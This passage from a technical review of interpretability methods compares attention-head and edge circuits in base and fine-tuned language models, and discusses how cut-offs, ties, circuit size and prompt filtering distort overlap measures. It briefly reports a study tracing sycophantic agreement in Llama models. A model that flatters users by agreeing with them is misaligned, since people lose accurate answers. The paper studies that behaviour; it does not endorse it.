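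This large change in behaviour makes the short form a good test case, since similar circuits would be unsurprising if the two models behaved alike. Pandere and colleagues scored each head by estimating how a small change in its output would affect the logit difference between the false answer and the true one. They listed the ten strongest heads favouring the prompt's answer (context heads) and the ten strongest favouring the learned answer (memory heads). They scored edges with EAP-IG, but only on the short form, because their implementation could not align long prompts in which the falsehood appears several times.

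### A rule for deciding between reweighting and rewiring

Besides their bar of 0.6 for a high Jaccard index, they decided in advance that an index below 0.3 would count as low. They also drew up a table of possible conclusions, in which "gating" is their word for reweighting:

| Node overlap | Edge overlap | Change in behaviour | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Small | No real change |
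| High | High | Large | Strict gating |
| High | Low | Large | Gating with rewired edges |
| Low | Low | Large | Rewiring |

Fixing the bands in advance is good practice, because it prevents researchers from choosing the threshold that suits their result. The results were as follows, with the number of shared items recovered from the published indices:

| Model family | Context heads shared | Memory heads shared | Mean node Jaccard | Top 50 edges shared | Edge Jaccard |
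|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0.74 | 38 | 0.61 |
| Qwen | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.60 | 28 | 0.39 |
| Gemma | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.82 | 35 | 0.54 |

Pandere and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning had gated the circuit in all three families. They called the result strict gating in Llama, and gating with ambiguous edges in Qwen and Gemma.

Two of these verdicts only narrowly meet their thresholds. Qwen's mean node index is 0.603 before rounding, just 0.003 above the threshold of 0.6. With one fewer shared head in either list, the mean would have been about 0.54 or 0.55, and the table has no conclusion for a node overlap between 0.3 and 0.6. Llama's strict gating verdict depends on a single edge, since 37 shared edges would have given an index of 0.59. The edge figures also vary with the cut-off.

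Other measurements offer some support for the conclusion about Qwen's nodes. When Pandere and colleagues ranked all the heads in one list, regardless of which answer each head favoured, the base and tuned Qwen models shared nine of their top ten heads, and all ten on the long prompts. But the index for the top 20 heads on the short prompts was only 0.54.

A more basic problem is that whether a result counts as rewiring depends only on node overlap. Two lists of ten heads would have to share no more than four. If a tuned model used the same ten heads but had entirely new connections between them, it would count as a kind of gating in the table. Wang and colleagues reported something close to this for arithmetic, and they treated the new edges as the main finding.

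Every overlap was far above the random baseline, with p-values of at most $7 \times 10^{-15}$ for nodes and $3 \times 10^{-93}$ for edges. But Pandere and colleagues did not measure a repeat-discovery baseline, so the noise in their circuits is unknown, and the significance tests cannot show whether tuning caused the differences. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports edge overlaps of 0.37 to 0.79 between circuits found in the same unchanged model on different sets of prompts, and all three base-to-tuned edge overlaps fall within that range. However, the circuits in that paper were much larger, with 400 to 3,600 edges, and Pandere and colleagues used identical prompts for the base and tuned models in each family, which should have cancelled some of the noise.

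The threshold of 0.6 may also be low for nodes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits for different tasks in Gemma-2 models, keeping the top 10% of components. With EAP-IG, the circuits for every pair of tasks had a Jaccard index between 0.62 and 1.00, and those for Boolean logic and indirect object identification were identical. All of these circuits would count as preserved under the 0.6 threshold. A list of ten heads is far more selective (1.5% of the heads in Llama-3.2-3B), so high overlap there is stronger evidence of preservation, but it may still partly reflect heads that matter for many tasks.

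### What happened when the heads were disabled

Pandere and colleagues also changed the heads' outputs directly, which is stronger evidence than an attribution score. They took either the top five context heads or the top five memory heads and amplified their outputs, replaced them with an average, or set them to zero. For each of these six interventions, they had predicted whether the model would repeat the falsehood more or less often, and all 36 predictions across six models were correct. They calculated a probability of $2^{-36}$ that this would happen by chance, but that assumes the tests were independent, and many of them changed the same heads in slightly different ways.

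The five context heads were nearly as important to the repetition of falsehoods after tuning as before it. Averaging them out reduced the share of falsehoods repeated by 46% of its starting value in the base Llama model and 38% in the tuned one, 64% and 55% in Qwen, and 95% and 92% in Gemma. In percentage points, the reductions were much smaller after tuning (31 before and 10 after in Llama, 41 and 12 in Qwen, and 83 and 34 in Gemma), mainly because the tuned models repeated fewer falsehoods to begin with.

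Random sets of five heads from the same half of the network had almost no effect on average. In all six models, the context heads had a larger effect than any of ten random sets. The evidence is weaker for memory heads, whose effect was within the random range in both Llama models.

These experiments support the claim that the heads kept their importance, but they don't test the connections. The top heads were mostly in the upper half of the network before and after tuning, and their median layer moved by at most two. Their location doesn't show where the change in behaviour began, because a late head can contribute less after tuning even if its own weights are unchanged, when its input from earlier parts of the model has changed.

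*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses patching to measure the effects of heads in Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version, and finds larger differences between the models in early heads than in late ones. The ten strongest late heads had almost the same average effect in both models (0.118 and 0.117). The ten strongest early heads in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model.

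Choosing the ten strongest heads in the tuned model exaggerates that second contrast, because measurement error will have put some of them in the top ten. Across all the early heads, a regression of tuned effects on base effects gave a slope of 1.33, a smaller increase. The tuned model's prompts also kept the chat template, which may have affected the heads that process the prompt first. Even so, the pattern looks like reweighting concentrated in one part of the circuit, and a comparison of late heads alone would not have shown it.

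### The pull of an irrelevant number

Owusu and colleagues studied anchoring in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and their instruction-tuned versions. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine answers. In one example, the correct answer was 27 days, and an unrelated sentence about a slot machine mentioned either 15 or 49. A control prompt had a string of X's in place of the number. They measured the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the answer that matched the irrelevant number. They used each question with its answers in four different orders, which gave 400 prompt pairs for the low numbers and 400 for the high ones.

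Low numbers lowered the estimates and high numbers raised them in all four models. Instruction tuning increased both effects in Qwen. In Llama, it increased the effect of low numbers and reduced the effect of high numbers.

Owusu and colleagues then found circuits with EAP-IG and kept the top 5% of edges. The Jaccard index between the base and tuned models' circuits was 0.47 to 0.49, so about 65% of each circuit was shared. The index between the low-number and high-number circuits within one model was 0.49 to 0.55, with 66% to 71% shared. Tuning thus changed the circuit only slightly more than switching the irrelevant number between low and high did.

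They interpret these figures as showing that instruction tuning preserves part of the circuit but changes which edges rank highest. Even this cautious interpretation is uncertain, because the comparison within one model shows that about a third of the edges can differ without any training. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) also reports differences within one model, using other tasks. Its circuits for variants of a task, also at 5% of edges, have mean Jaccard indices between 0.30 and 0.66.

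These baselines are imperfect because the low-number and high-number circuits came from different prompts and had different target answers, while the base and tuned models received the same prompts. Those differences would tend to lower the overlap within a model, so tuning could have a larger effect than it appears from the small gap.

Tuning hardly changed where the high-scoring edges started, which was mainly in the middle and later layers in Qwen and in earlier layers in Llama. Owusu and colleagues also ran each base model's circuit in its tuned version, and vice versa. The circuits transferred less reliably than the edge overlap might suggest, especially the small ones.

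The output measure also tracked behaviour less closely in the tuned Llama model. For high numbers, its correlation with the actual shift in the model's estimates was 0.75 in the base model and 0.18 in the tuned one. The tuned circuit may therefore describe the competition between two answers without explaining much of the anchoring effect.

### Preservation depends on what is compared

Other comparisons of released pairs have mostly found that tuned models reuse parts of the base model. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) examines attention heads that represent the task a prompt calls for. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, most of these heads were the same before and after instruction tuning and had effects of similar size. For most tasks, the tuned model had additional heads of this kind.

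Post-training seems to change some behaviours more than others. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares base models with SFT and fully tuned versions. The models stored factual knowledge in largely the same places, and the direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones stayed similar, but the direction associated with refusing a request was different. This makes sense if pretraining teaches facts and post-training teaches most of a model's refusals. Given these differences, high overlap for one behaviour is weak evidence of high overlap for another.

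Preference tuning may leave an old mechanism in place and teach the model to bypass it. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues that found this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The base model's circuit might then no longer explain the tuned model's behaviour, even though the parts that produced the old behaviour still work.

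### Circuits before and after reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025, for the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference) compared four released pairs of models with about seven billion parameters each. The earlier model in each pair had gone through SFT. Three of the later models were then trained with PPO or GRPO, reinforcement-learning methods that reward the model for answers it generates during training. The fourth was trained with DPO.

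They scored edges with a version of EAP that estimates the effect of removing a signal. Each node was a whole attention layer or MLP block, so a model had only about 60 nodes and the analysis could not show changes between individual heads. They used maths questions that both models answered correctly, with answers of similar length, and scored each model on its own answer.

They compared the overall distribution of edge scores and did not calculate how many edges the two models shared. On the school maths problems in GSM8K, using the longest answer excerpts they tested, the average absolute score rose by 13% in the DeepSeek-Math pair and 20% in the Mistral pair, and fell by 1% in the DPO pair. Kurtosis, which is high when a few extreme edges dominate, fell from 402 to 249 in DeepSeek-Math, from 316 to 218 in Mistral, and from 781 to 673 in the DPO pair.

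Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning engages more of the model's pathways. The increase in the average score is weak evidence for this, because the scores are in units of each model's loss on its own text and could rise without any change in the edges' relative importance. The drop in kurtosis is more convincing, because kurtosis doesn't change when every score is multiplied by the same number. Neither result distinguishes reweighting, in which the same edges become more equal in score, from rewiring, in which new edges join them.

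The contrast with DPO rests on one pair, which also differed from the others in its training data and starting model. Zhang and colleagues attribute this contrast to PPO and GRPO training on answers the model has just generated. They also trained a small Qwen model with GRPO and varied how random its generated answers were. With less randomness, the average edge score rose more and accuracy reached 51.2%, compared with about 36.5% with more randomness. They take this as evidence that the internal changes cause the improvement. But randomness affects the whole training process, so the higher edge scores could equally result from better learning.

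### New heads in reasoning models

*Thinking Sparks!* makes the strongest case for new components. It compares Qwen2.5-Math models with versions of Qwen that DeepSeek had distilled, meaning trained to imitate the reasoning of its larger R1 model. The distilled model's circuit kept about two thirds of the attention heads and all the MLP blocks from the original circuit, and it included many new heads.

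Some of this difference comes from the prompts. For the original model, the clean prompt contained an answer in its own style and the corrupted prompt contained one in the reasoning model's style. For the reasoning model, the styles were swapped. The circuits were therefore for different tasks, each favouring a different style of answer, and might have differed even if the researchers had run both comparisons in a single model.

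The ablation results are also mixed. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, disabling a group of new heads lowered the score on a 2024 maths competition from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. On another set of competition problems, the score fell from 66.2% to 59.0%. But disabling heads that were only in the original model's circuit lowered it more, to 53.0%, so heads that had supposedly left the circuit were still important in the distilled model. In the seven-billion-parameter version, disabling the new heads raised the 2024 competition score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

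The same study also trains its own models and identifies their circuits every 100 training steps. During SFT, the circuits gained new heads, and most of these stayed. During GRPO, fewer heads appeared, and many of them disappeared again as the reward rose and fell. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning makes smaller adjustments. However, the learning rate for SFT was 40 times that of the main GRPO run, so GRPO's smaller steps may explain some of the difference.

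### A case with much lower overlap

Overlap can fall far below the levels found for instruction tuning. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compared ordinary language models with versions that other researchers had retrained as masked diffusion models. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. The paper paired Qwen2.5-7B with Dream and Llama-2-7B with DiffuLLaMA.

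For each task, Kong and colleagues used 500 prompts that both models in a pair answered correctly and kept the top 1,000 edges. The Jaccard indices were:

| Task | Qwen and Dream | Llama and DiffuLLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 0.193 | 0.088 |
| Greater-Than | 0.290 | 0.054 |
| Countdown (reach a target number by arithmetic) | 0.008 | 0.032 |
| Filling in missing phrases | 0.225 | 0.018 |

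All eight would count as low under Pandere and colleagues' bands, though the circuits in that study were much smaller. In the Qwen pair, the two Countdown circuits shared only about 16 of their 1,000 edges, and the average position of the high-scoring components moved from layer 16.5 to layer 4.8.

Shared edges could be important even when the index was low. For indirect object identification in the Qwen pair, the two circuits had about 324 edges in common. Disabling them reduced accuracy to 28.1%, while disabling the same number of edges that were not shared left it at 92.4%. Kong and colleagues therefore describe this circuit as substantially preserved despite its index of 0.193. Because the training objective, the data and the way the models generate text all changed together, they do not attribute the differences to any one of these.

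### Comparison with the arithmetic results

The numbers in the two studies are closer than Pandere and colleagues suggest when they contrast their findings with those of Wang and colleagues. When the change rate from the arithmetic study is computed once for each of Pandere and colleagues' model pairs, from base to tuned, it is 48% for edges and 30% for heads in Llama, 88% and 50% in Qwen, and 60% and 20% in Gemma. Edges changed 1.6 to 3 times as much as heads in these pairs, and two to three times as much as nodes on several of the arithmetic tasks.

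The agreement may be partly accidental, because the arithmetic rates average many small steps and are subject to saturation, which does not affect separately ranked heads. But selecting 50 edges out of at least 87,000 is much stricter than selecting ten heads out of a few hundred, which could also make edges look less stable.

There are still good reasons why the circuits themselves might have changed differently. To handle a contradiction, a model must choose between an answer in the prompt and one it has already learned. The base models could produce both, so tuning could alter their choices by strengthening or weakening existing heads. Pythia-1.4B got most of its arithmetic problems wrong before fine-tuning, so it may have needed new connections to do better. Its fine-tuning also concentrated on arithmetic, whereas the developers of Llama, Qwen and Gemma trained their models for a wide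 range of uses.

The base model's initial skill at a task is unlikely to explain all of the differences in overlap. Llama solved 94% of the Greater-Than prompts and 25% of the Countdown problems, but its edge overlap with DiffuLLaMA was very low on both tasks, at 0.054 and 0.032 respectively.

The studies also used different cut-offs. Wang and colleagues' top 5% of edges includes many weak connections that a list of 50 leaves out. Owusu and colleagues used the same percentage with instruction-tuned models and found that about a third of the edges differed. To separate these explanations, researchers could test arithmetic and contradictory prompts in the same pairs of models, use the same cut-offs for both kinds of prompt, and repeat circuit discovery in each model.

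## How cut-offs, ties and circuit size change the answer

Attribution scores are continuous, but an edge is either in a circuit or not. A cut-off can therefore separate nearly identical scores and group very different ones together. This may explain some of the disagreement between studies that kept different numbers of edges.

### Small changes near the cut-off

Suppose a base model has eight edges, labelled A to H, and two teams fine-tune it in different ways:

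| Edge | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10 | 9 | 6 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 2 | 1 |
| First tuned model | 10 | 9 | 6 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 2 | 1 |
| Second tuned model | 30 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 2 | 1 |

The first team's training changed only three scores, none by more than 0.2. If the circuit is the top three edges, the Jaccard index between the base and tuned circuits is 1. With the top four it drops to 0.6, because D is fourth in the base model and E is fourth in the tuned one. With the top five it is 0.67, and with the top six it returns to 1. The weighted overlap, which uses the scores themselves, is 42.8/43.2, or 0.99.

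Weighted overlap avoids the problem only if it uses every edge's real score in both models. Some programs store a circuit as a list of selected edges and treat all other scores as zero. If such a program kept only the top four edges, D would count as 5.1 in the base model and 0 in the tuned one, and the weighted overlap would fall from 0.99 to 0.71.

In the second tuned model, by contrast, edge A's score has tripled and its share of the total has risen from 23% to 50%, but the order of the edges has not changed. The Jaccard index is therefore 1 at every cut-off, and the rank correlation is also 1. Only the weighted overlap reflects the change, at 0.57 after scaling each model's scores to the same total.

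In this example, the safe places to cut are after C and after F, where the next score is clearly lower. A researcher could look for such a gap in the base model's scores and fix the cut-off there before scoring the tuned model. Real circuits may not have such a gap. Méloux and colleagues varied the settings while keeping the model unchanged, and found 464 edges at least once. Of these, 231 appeared in at least 10% of the circuits and 94 in at least 30%, a gradual decline with no obvious line between the circuit and everything else.

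### Three model families at five cut-offs

Pandere and colleagues settled on the top 50 edges in advance, but they also published the edge Jaccard index between the base and tuned models at four other cut-offs:

| Edges kept | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Top 20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Top 50 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Top 100 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Top 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

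Under the paper's limits of 0.6 for high overlap and 0.3 for low, all three families would count as strict gating at the top 10 edges, only Llama would at the top 50, and none would at the top 1,000. Llama would not qualify at the top 20, because sharing 15 of those edges gives an index of exactly 0.60, which is not above the threshold. The paper describes the values at the top 1,000 as low, but they are all above its limit of 0.3. The cut-off can therefore change the verdict from strict gating to ambiguous, but no cut-off in the table would support a verdict of rewired edges.

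Counting shared edges at several cut-offs shows where in the ranking a base model and its tuned version diverge. Qwen's base and tuned models share 15 of their top 20 edges, but extending both lists to 50 adds only 13 shared edges. For Llama, the same extension adds 23, and extending the lists from 50 to 100 adds another 40. The next 900 edges add only about 560. Qwen's overlap therefore starts to drop among edges that a small circuit would include, while Llama's drops only among weaker edges.

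In both Llama and Qwen, the base and tuned circuits share eight of their top 10 edges and 15 of their top 20. But their rank-biased overlap, which gives the most weight to the top of the list, is 0.83 in Llama and 0.53 in Qwen. Most of that gap must come from the order of the edges within the top 10. Tuning apparently kept most of Qwen's strongest edges but reordered them, a change that the Jaccard index at the top 10 can't detect.

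Overlap can fall or rise as the lists get longer. When the lists grew from the top 10 to the top 20 attention heads, Qwen's index fell on the short prompts, but Gemma's rose from 0.67 to 0.90 on the long ones.

### Fixing the cut-off or reporting the whole curve

Although choosing the cut-off in advance prevents a researcher from trying several and publishing the most convenient, it doesn't make the chosen number right. Fifty edges is a common-sense size for a circuit that people hope to understand, but it isn't based on any property of the models. It is also a stricter cut-off for larger graphs. In the study by Pandere and colleagues, 50 edges made up about 0.06% of the smallest graph and 0.01% of the largest.

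The alternative is to plot overlap against the number of edges kept. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* does this for nodes and edges in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, although it compares circuits for different tasks, not checkpoints. A curve shows whether a result holds across a wide range of cut-offs or only at one. In the Qwen comparison above, for example, the edge overlap is between 0.35 and 0.39 at all three cut-offs from 50 to 1,000, which is more informative than the single value at 50.

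Readers can still choose the part of a curve they prefer, and neighbouring points are not independent evidence, since the top 100 edges include the top 50. Chance overlap also rises with circuit size, so the baselines need curves too. Naming a main cut-off in advance works well alongside publishing the full curve, and a researcher can also say beforehand over what range of cut-offs a conclusion must hold. The weighted overlap belongs beside the curve because the curve can stay flat at 1 when the scores have changed a great deal, as in the second tuned model.

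### Tied scores

A cut-off can also fall in the middle of a group of nodes or edges with exactly the same score. The program then keeps only some of them, usually those that come first in its list. The list has the same order for two models with the same architecture, so breaking ties this way tends to make their circuits overlap more.

Suppose the same 100 heads tie for the ten places in each model's circuit. If we take the first ten in the list for both models, the circuits are identical and the Jaccard index is 1. If we choose ten at random for each model, the circuits share one head on average, and the index is about 0.05. Neither number sensibly describes two models in which the same 100 heads matter equally.

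Sheng and Fu found an extreme case of this when they compared a dense model for writing formal proofs with a weight-sparse one, which had 75% of its weights at zero. Both had about 416 million parameters and had gone through reinforcement learning. The two models were trained differently, and neither was a fine-tuned version of the other, so the low overlaps are little evidence of how much fine-tuning changes a circuit. The same counting problems still affect comparisons between a base model and its fine-tuned version.

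They scored each head by the number of selected connections that passed through it. These scores are whole numbers, and many of the 1,024 heads tied. When list order settled the ties, the top ten heads of the dense and sparse models had an average Jaccard index of 0.67 on examples that both models solved. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, leaving the circuits and scores unchanged, the average fell to 0.03. That is still about five times the value expected for two random sets of ten heads, but it no longer suggests that the models use the same heads.

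Two further checks gave similar results. Sheng and Fu adapted EAP-IG to score individual weights and added up the scores for each head, which left no ties at the cut-off. The top ten heads had an overlap index of 0.006, against 0.005 for random choices. They also measured each head's effect directly, by replacing its output and recording how much the model's error grew, and the overlap was again 0.006. Both checks used models from a different training seed, so they do not exactly repeat the first comparison.

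Sheng and Fu's comparisons between training seeds also gave a suspiciously high overlap. With 90% of the weights at zero and ties broken by list order, pairs of models trained from different seeds had a head overlap of 0.95, although there is no reason to expect heads with the same number to do the same job in both models. List order is the most likely explanation, but Sheng and Fu did not repeat that comparison with random tie-breaking.

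Exact ties are rare with EAP-IG because its scores are long decimals. They become common if a researcher ranks nodes by how many selected edges touch them, or sets a cut-off so low that it reaches edges with a score of zero. A simple remedy is to keep all the tied items or none. If the circuits must have a fixed size, the researcher can break the ties at random many times and report the average overlap.

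### When the top ten is most of the list

The choice of baseline can also change the conclusion. In Sheng and Fu's comparison of connection groups, the overlap of 0.163 between the dense and sparse models barely exceeded the score-weighted baseline of 0.155. A baseline that ignored the scores was lower, at 0.126, which made the difference just significant (p = 0.04). Models with 25% or 50% of their weights set to zero overlapped more with the dense model, at 0.287 and 0.326, against score-weighted baselines of 0.215 and 0.186.

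Extracting a circuit twice from the same model gave a much higher overlap, 0.78 to 0.80. In the sparse model, chance gave nearly as much, because there were so few groups to choose from that a cut-off of ten was too generous. In the dense model, the chance baseline was only about 0.6, so nearly the same overlap was better evidence of repeatability. Sheng and Fu also compared the order of the groups, using rank-biased overlap. Both models scored 0.86 to 0.88, while shuffled rankings scored about 0.4, which indicates that extraction was repeatable in both.

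The experiments that gave 0.163 between models and 0.78 to 0.80 within one model used different training seeds, different versions of the extraction code and slightly different sets of tasks, so the figures are not directly comparable.

Sheng and Fu recommend that every circuit study state which kind of graph it reports, its methods for extracting and pruning the graph, scoring items and breaking ties, and the random baseline it used. They also ask for studies to state whether they treated a head's query and key inputs separately, and whether the claim concerns heads, connections or something coarser, and to include control experiments that show where the claim stops holding. For a comparison of checkpoints, it would also help to report how many items have scores so close to the cut-off that a small change could move them across it.

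### Circuits of unequal size

When researchers take the smallest circuit that reaches a chosen level of faithfulness, often 85%, the two models' circuits may differ in size, which limits how high their Jaccard index can be.

The difference can be large even between closely related models. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained two copies of GPT-2 small further on the same billion tokens of text. One copy had ordinary training and the other had adversarial training, in which an algorithm slightly alters the model's inputs to make its errors worse and the model learns to handle the altered inputs. Both copies still answered over 99% of indirect object identification prompts correctly. The table gives the number of edges each copy needed to reach a given faithfulness. The last column is calculated from those sizes and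 gives the highest Jaccard index the two circuits could have.

| Faithfulness target | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Highest possible Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 | 0.51 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 | 0.13 |

The adversarially trained model needs the larger circuit at a 70% faithfulness target but the smaller one at 90%. The order reverses because faithfulness levels off as a circuit grows. In the model with ordinary training, it rose quickly to about 85% and then very slowly, so a slightly higher target required thousands of extra edges. The exact sizes are uncertain because Elimadi tested only certain ones, most of them about double the one before. A listed size of 4,000 means that 2,000 edges were too few and 4,000 were enough. The gap at the higher targets appeared again with a different collection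 of training text, where reaching 95% took 8,000 edges in the ordinary model and 2,000 in the adversarially trained one.

Sheng and Fu saw a similar reversal when they varied the limit on how much a model's error could grow after pruning. They compared models whose earlier training had covered simple proofs, combined proofs or both. The models trained on both had the largest circuits on average under the strictest limit, but the models trained only on simple proofs had the largest under the four looser limits. Fewer than a third of the searches met the strictest limit, so the ranking under that limit is less reliable.

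### Low overlap when one circuit contains the other

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) shows how unequal circuit sizes affect the Jaccard index in practice. The paper studies how models decide whether a sentence should continue with a person or a thing. For example, "The victim was examined by the" should continue with a person, such as a doctor, while "The victim was blinded by the" is more likely to continue with a thing, such as a flash. The researchers used EAP-IG and took the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%, counting all the connections between two components as one edge.

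One study used two selections of prompts to find two circuits in the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, one with 12,017 edges and the other with 8,836. The larger circuit contained 8,594 of the smaller one's edges, or 97%. The Jaccard index was only 0.70, mostly because the circuits differed in size. With these sizes, it could not have exceeded 0.74 even if the larger circuit had contained every edge of the smaller one.

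The difference in size was partly an artifact of the procedure. Punzo and colleagues tested sizes for this model that increased by about 36% at each step. With one selection of prompts, a circuit of 8,836 edges passed with a faithfulness of 0.89. With the other, that size must have fallen short, since the procedure moved up to the next one, which only just passed at 0.856. A small difference in faithfulness therefore added more than 3,000 edges to one circuit.

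Changing the possible answers from common nouns to names gave a more extreme result in a Llama model. The original circuit had 16,806 edges, the new one had 1,358, and they shared 1,272. The Jaccard index was only 0.075, although 94% of the smaller circuit lay inside the larger. Neither number is a fair summary of the overlap. When the new circuit was extended to 16,806 edges, the index rose to 0.45, so the two circuits shared about 62% of their edges. Nearly all the strongest edges for names were in the original circuit, but the lower-ranked edges differed more between the two tasks.

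Unequal circuit sizes can distort a whole set of comparisons. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) ran circuit discovery for indirect object identification on GPT-2 small, using 15,840 combinations of published settings. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, with sizes from 10 to 10,000 edges. In about 18% of all pairs, one circuit had 10 edges and the other 10,000, so their Jaccard index could not exceed 0.001. The median index of 0.04 is low partly because of these size differences.

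Mahale then turned each circuit into a short statement about how large it was and whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers. Two circuits chosen at random led to different statements 73% of the time. Comparing only circuits found with the same threshold reduced this only to 71%, because their sizes still varied widely. Comparing only circuits of equal size reduced it to 27%. Some of that drop was inevitable because the statements included size, but the rate still fell from 57% to 27% when they covered only the layers.

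The comparison with chance also reversed. Discovered circuits disagreed more often than random ones when all sizes were pooled (73% against 68%), but less often within each size (27% against 42%). The reversal came from the node saturation described earlier. A random circuit of 1,000 or more edges touched every head and MLP block, so all the large random circuits led to the same statement.

### Fixed size or fixed faithfulness

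If circuit size is fixed, every circuit has the same number of edges and the Jaccard index can reach 1, but the circuits may not be equally faithful. Suppose a base model needs 2,000 edges to reach 85% faithfulness and fine-tuning has concentrated the behaviour in 500 of them. If the researcher keeps 2,000 edges in both models, the tuned circuit includes 1,500 that it does not need. In the worst case, none of those are in the base circuit, and the index is 500/3,500, or 0.14. If the researcher fixes faithfulness at 85% instead, the tuned circuit has 500 edges and the index is 500/2,000, or 0.25. Both values could be mistaken for evidence of rewiring, although the base circuit already contained every edge that the tuned model needs.

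Tuning can also change the quality of the ranking. Owusu and colleagues tested circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and summarised their faithfulness in one score. With plain EAP, the score fell after instruction tuning from 0.94 to 0.86 in one Qwen comparison and from 0.96 to 0.84 in one Llama comparison. With EAP-IG, it stayed above 0.91 in every tuned model. If a study used EAP and a fixed circuit size, its tuned circuits could be less faithful to their models than its base circuits, and this difference would account for some of the apparent change.

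Circuits with the same faithfulness aren't necessarily equally good either. In the Llama experiment with names, the 1,358-edge circuit had a faithfulness of 0.97 but preferred the right kind of answer on only 81% of the prompts, while the full model did so on all of them. The 6,143-edge circuit had a faithfulness of 1.54, which means its preference was about 50% stronger than the full model's. Choosing the first size with a faithfulness above 85% doesn't account for these differences.

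Comparing the base and tuned models' circuits at a fixed size shows whether the models rank the same edges highest, while comparing them at a fixed faithfulness shows how large a circuit each model needs. In the second comparison, the change in size may be as interesting as the overlap, and reporting sizes at several faithfulness targets, as Elimadi did, makes the comparison much safer. It also helps to report containment in both directions (the share of each circuit that is also in the other), which distinguishes a circuit that has shrunk from one that now uses different components, and to repeat the overlap at a few equal sizes with the faithfulness of both circuits.

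### Which prompts to keep

Researchers often discard the prompts that a model answers wrongly, because they want a circuit for the correct behaviour. When they compare two models, they have to decide which model's mistakes rule out a prompt.

Punzo and colleagues found each model's circuit twice, first from the prompts that model got right, then from those all four of their models got right. Each model got between 4,300 and 4,734 of the 9,532 prompt pairs right, and all four got 3,076 right. In GPT-2, Llama and Gemma, the circuit size stayed the same and the Jaccard index between the two circuits was 0.84 to 0.91. In Qwen, the size changed and the index fell to 0.70. Repeating discovery with different random samples of prompts gave an index of 0.8 to 1.0, so in the other three models the choice of prompts made little difference beyond sampling noise.

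The filter could matter much more in a comparison of a model before and after fine-tuning, when one version is far better at the task. In one of Wang and colleagues' arithmetic tasks, for example, the base model solved only 18% of the problems. Keeping only the problems that both checkpoints solved would leave at most 18% of them. This would favour finding that the circuit had survived, because it would remove the cases in which training changed the answer.

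If each checkpoint keeps only the prompts it answers correctly, the tuned model's circuit would come from a wider and probably harder set of problems, so some edges might differ because the prompts differ. Keeping every prompt, as Pandere and colleagues did, makes the inputs identical, but for a task like arithmetic, most of the base model's circuit would describe how it gets the answer wrong.

A researcher can measure the effect of the filter using the tuned model alone, by finding one circuit from the problems that both checkpoints solve and another from those that only the tuned model solves, with the same number of prompts and edges for each. If the two circuits overlap as much as circuits from two random samples of problems would, the shared problems are a fair guide to the rest. If they overlap less, the tuned model handles the newly learned problems differently, and a comparison restricted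 to shared successes would miss this.

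## Running one model's circuit inside the other

Suppose the circuits of a base model and its tuned version share half their edges. The other half of the base circuit may have been essential to the behaviour or may have made almost no difference, and we can't tell which from overlap alone. A more direct test is to run the base model's circuit inside the tuned model and measure how much of the tuned model's behaviour it reproduces. Chhabra and colleagues did this with GPT-2's circuit for indirect object identification, and Ou and colleagues did something similar with circuits for recalling facts.

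### How the test works

Only the list of edges moves from one model to the other. The steps are:

1. Find the circuit in the base model and list its edges.
2. Run the tuned model on the corrupted prompt and record every node's output.
3. Run the tuned model on the clean prompt. Leave the listed edges alone, and on every other edge substitute the output recorded in step 2.
4. Compare the result with the intact tuned model's behaviour.

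In the notation of Hanna and colleagues, the input to a node $v$ in step 3 is

$$\sum_{u} \left( i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \right)$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ is on the list and 0 if it is not, $z'_u$ is the recorded output of $u$ on the corrupted prompt, and $z_u$ is its output in the current run. A listed edge does not always carry a fully clean signal, because $u$ may itself have received corrupted input. If the list omits one edge near the start of a path, the rest of that path can become useless.

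Faithfulness is again the share of the gap between corrupted and clean performance that the circuit recovers, with every value measured in the tuned model. Using the base model's corrupted activations or dividing by its performance would mix the two models and make the score hard to interpret.

In the following hypothetical example, the output measure is a logit difference that is zero on corrupted prompts in both models. Faithfulness is in brackets.

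| What runs on the clean prompts | In the base model | In the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| The model's own circuit | 3.6 (0.90) | 9.0 (0.90) |
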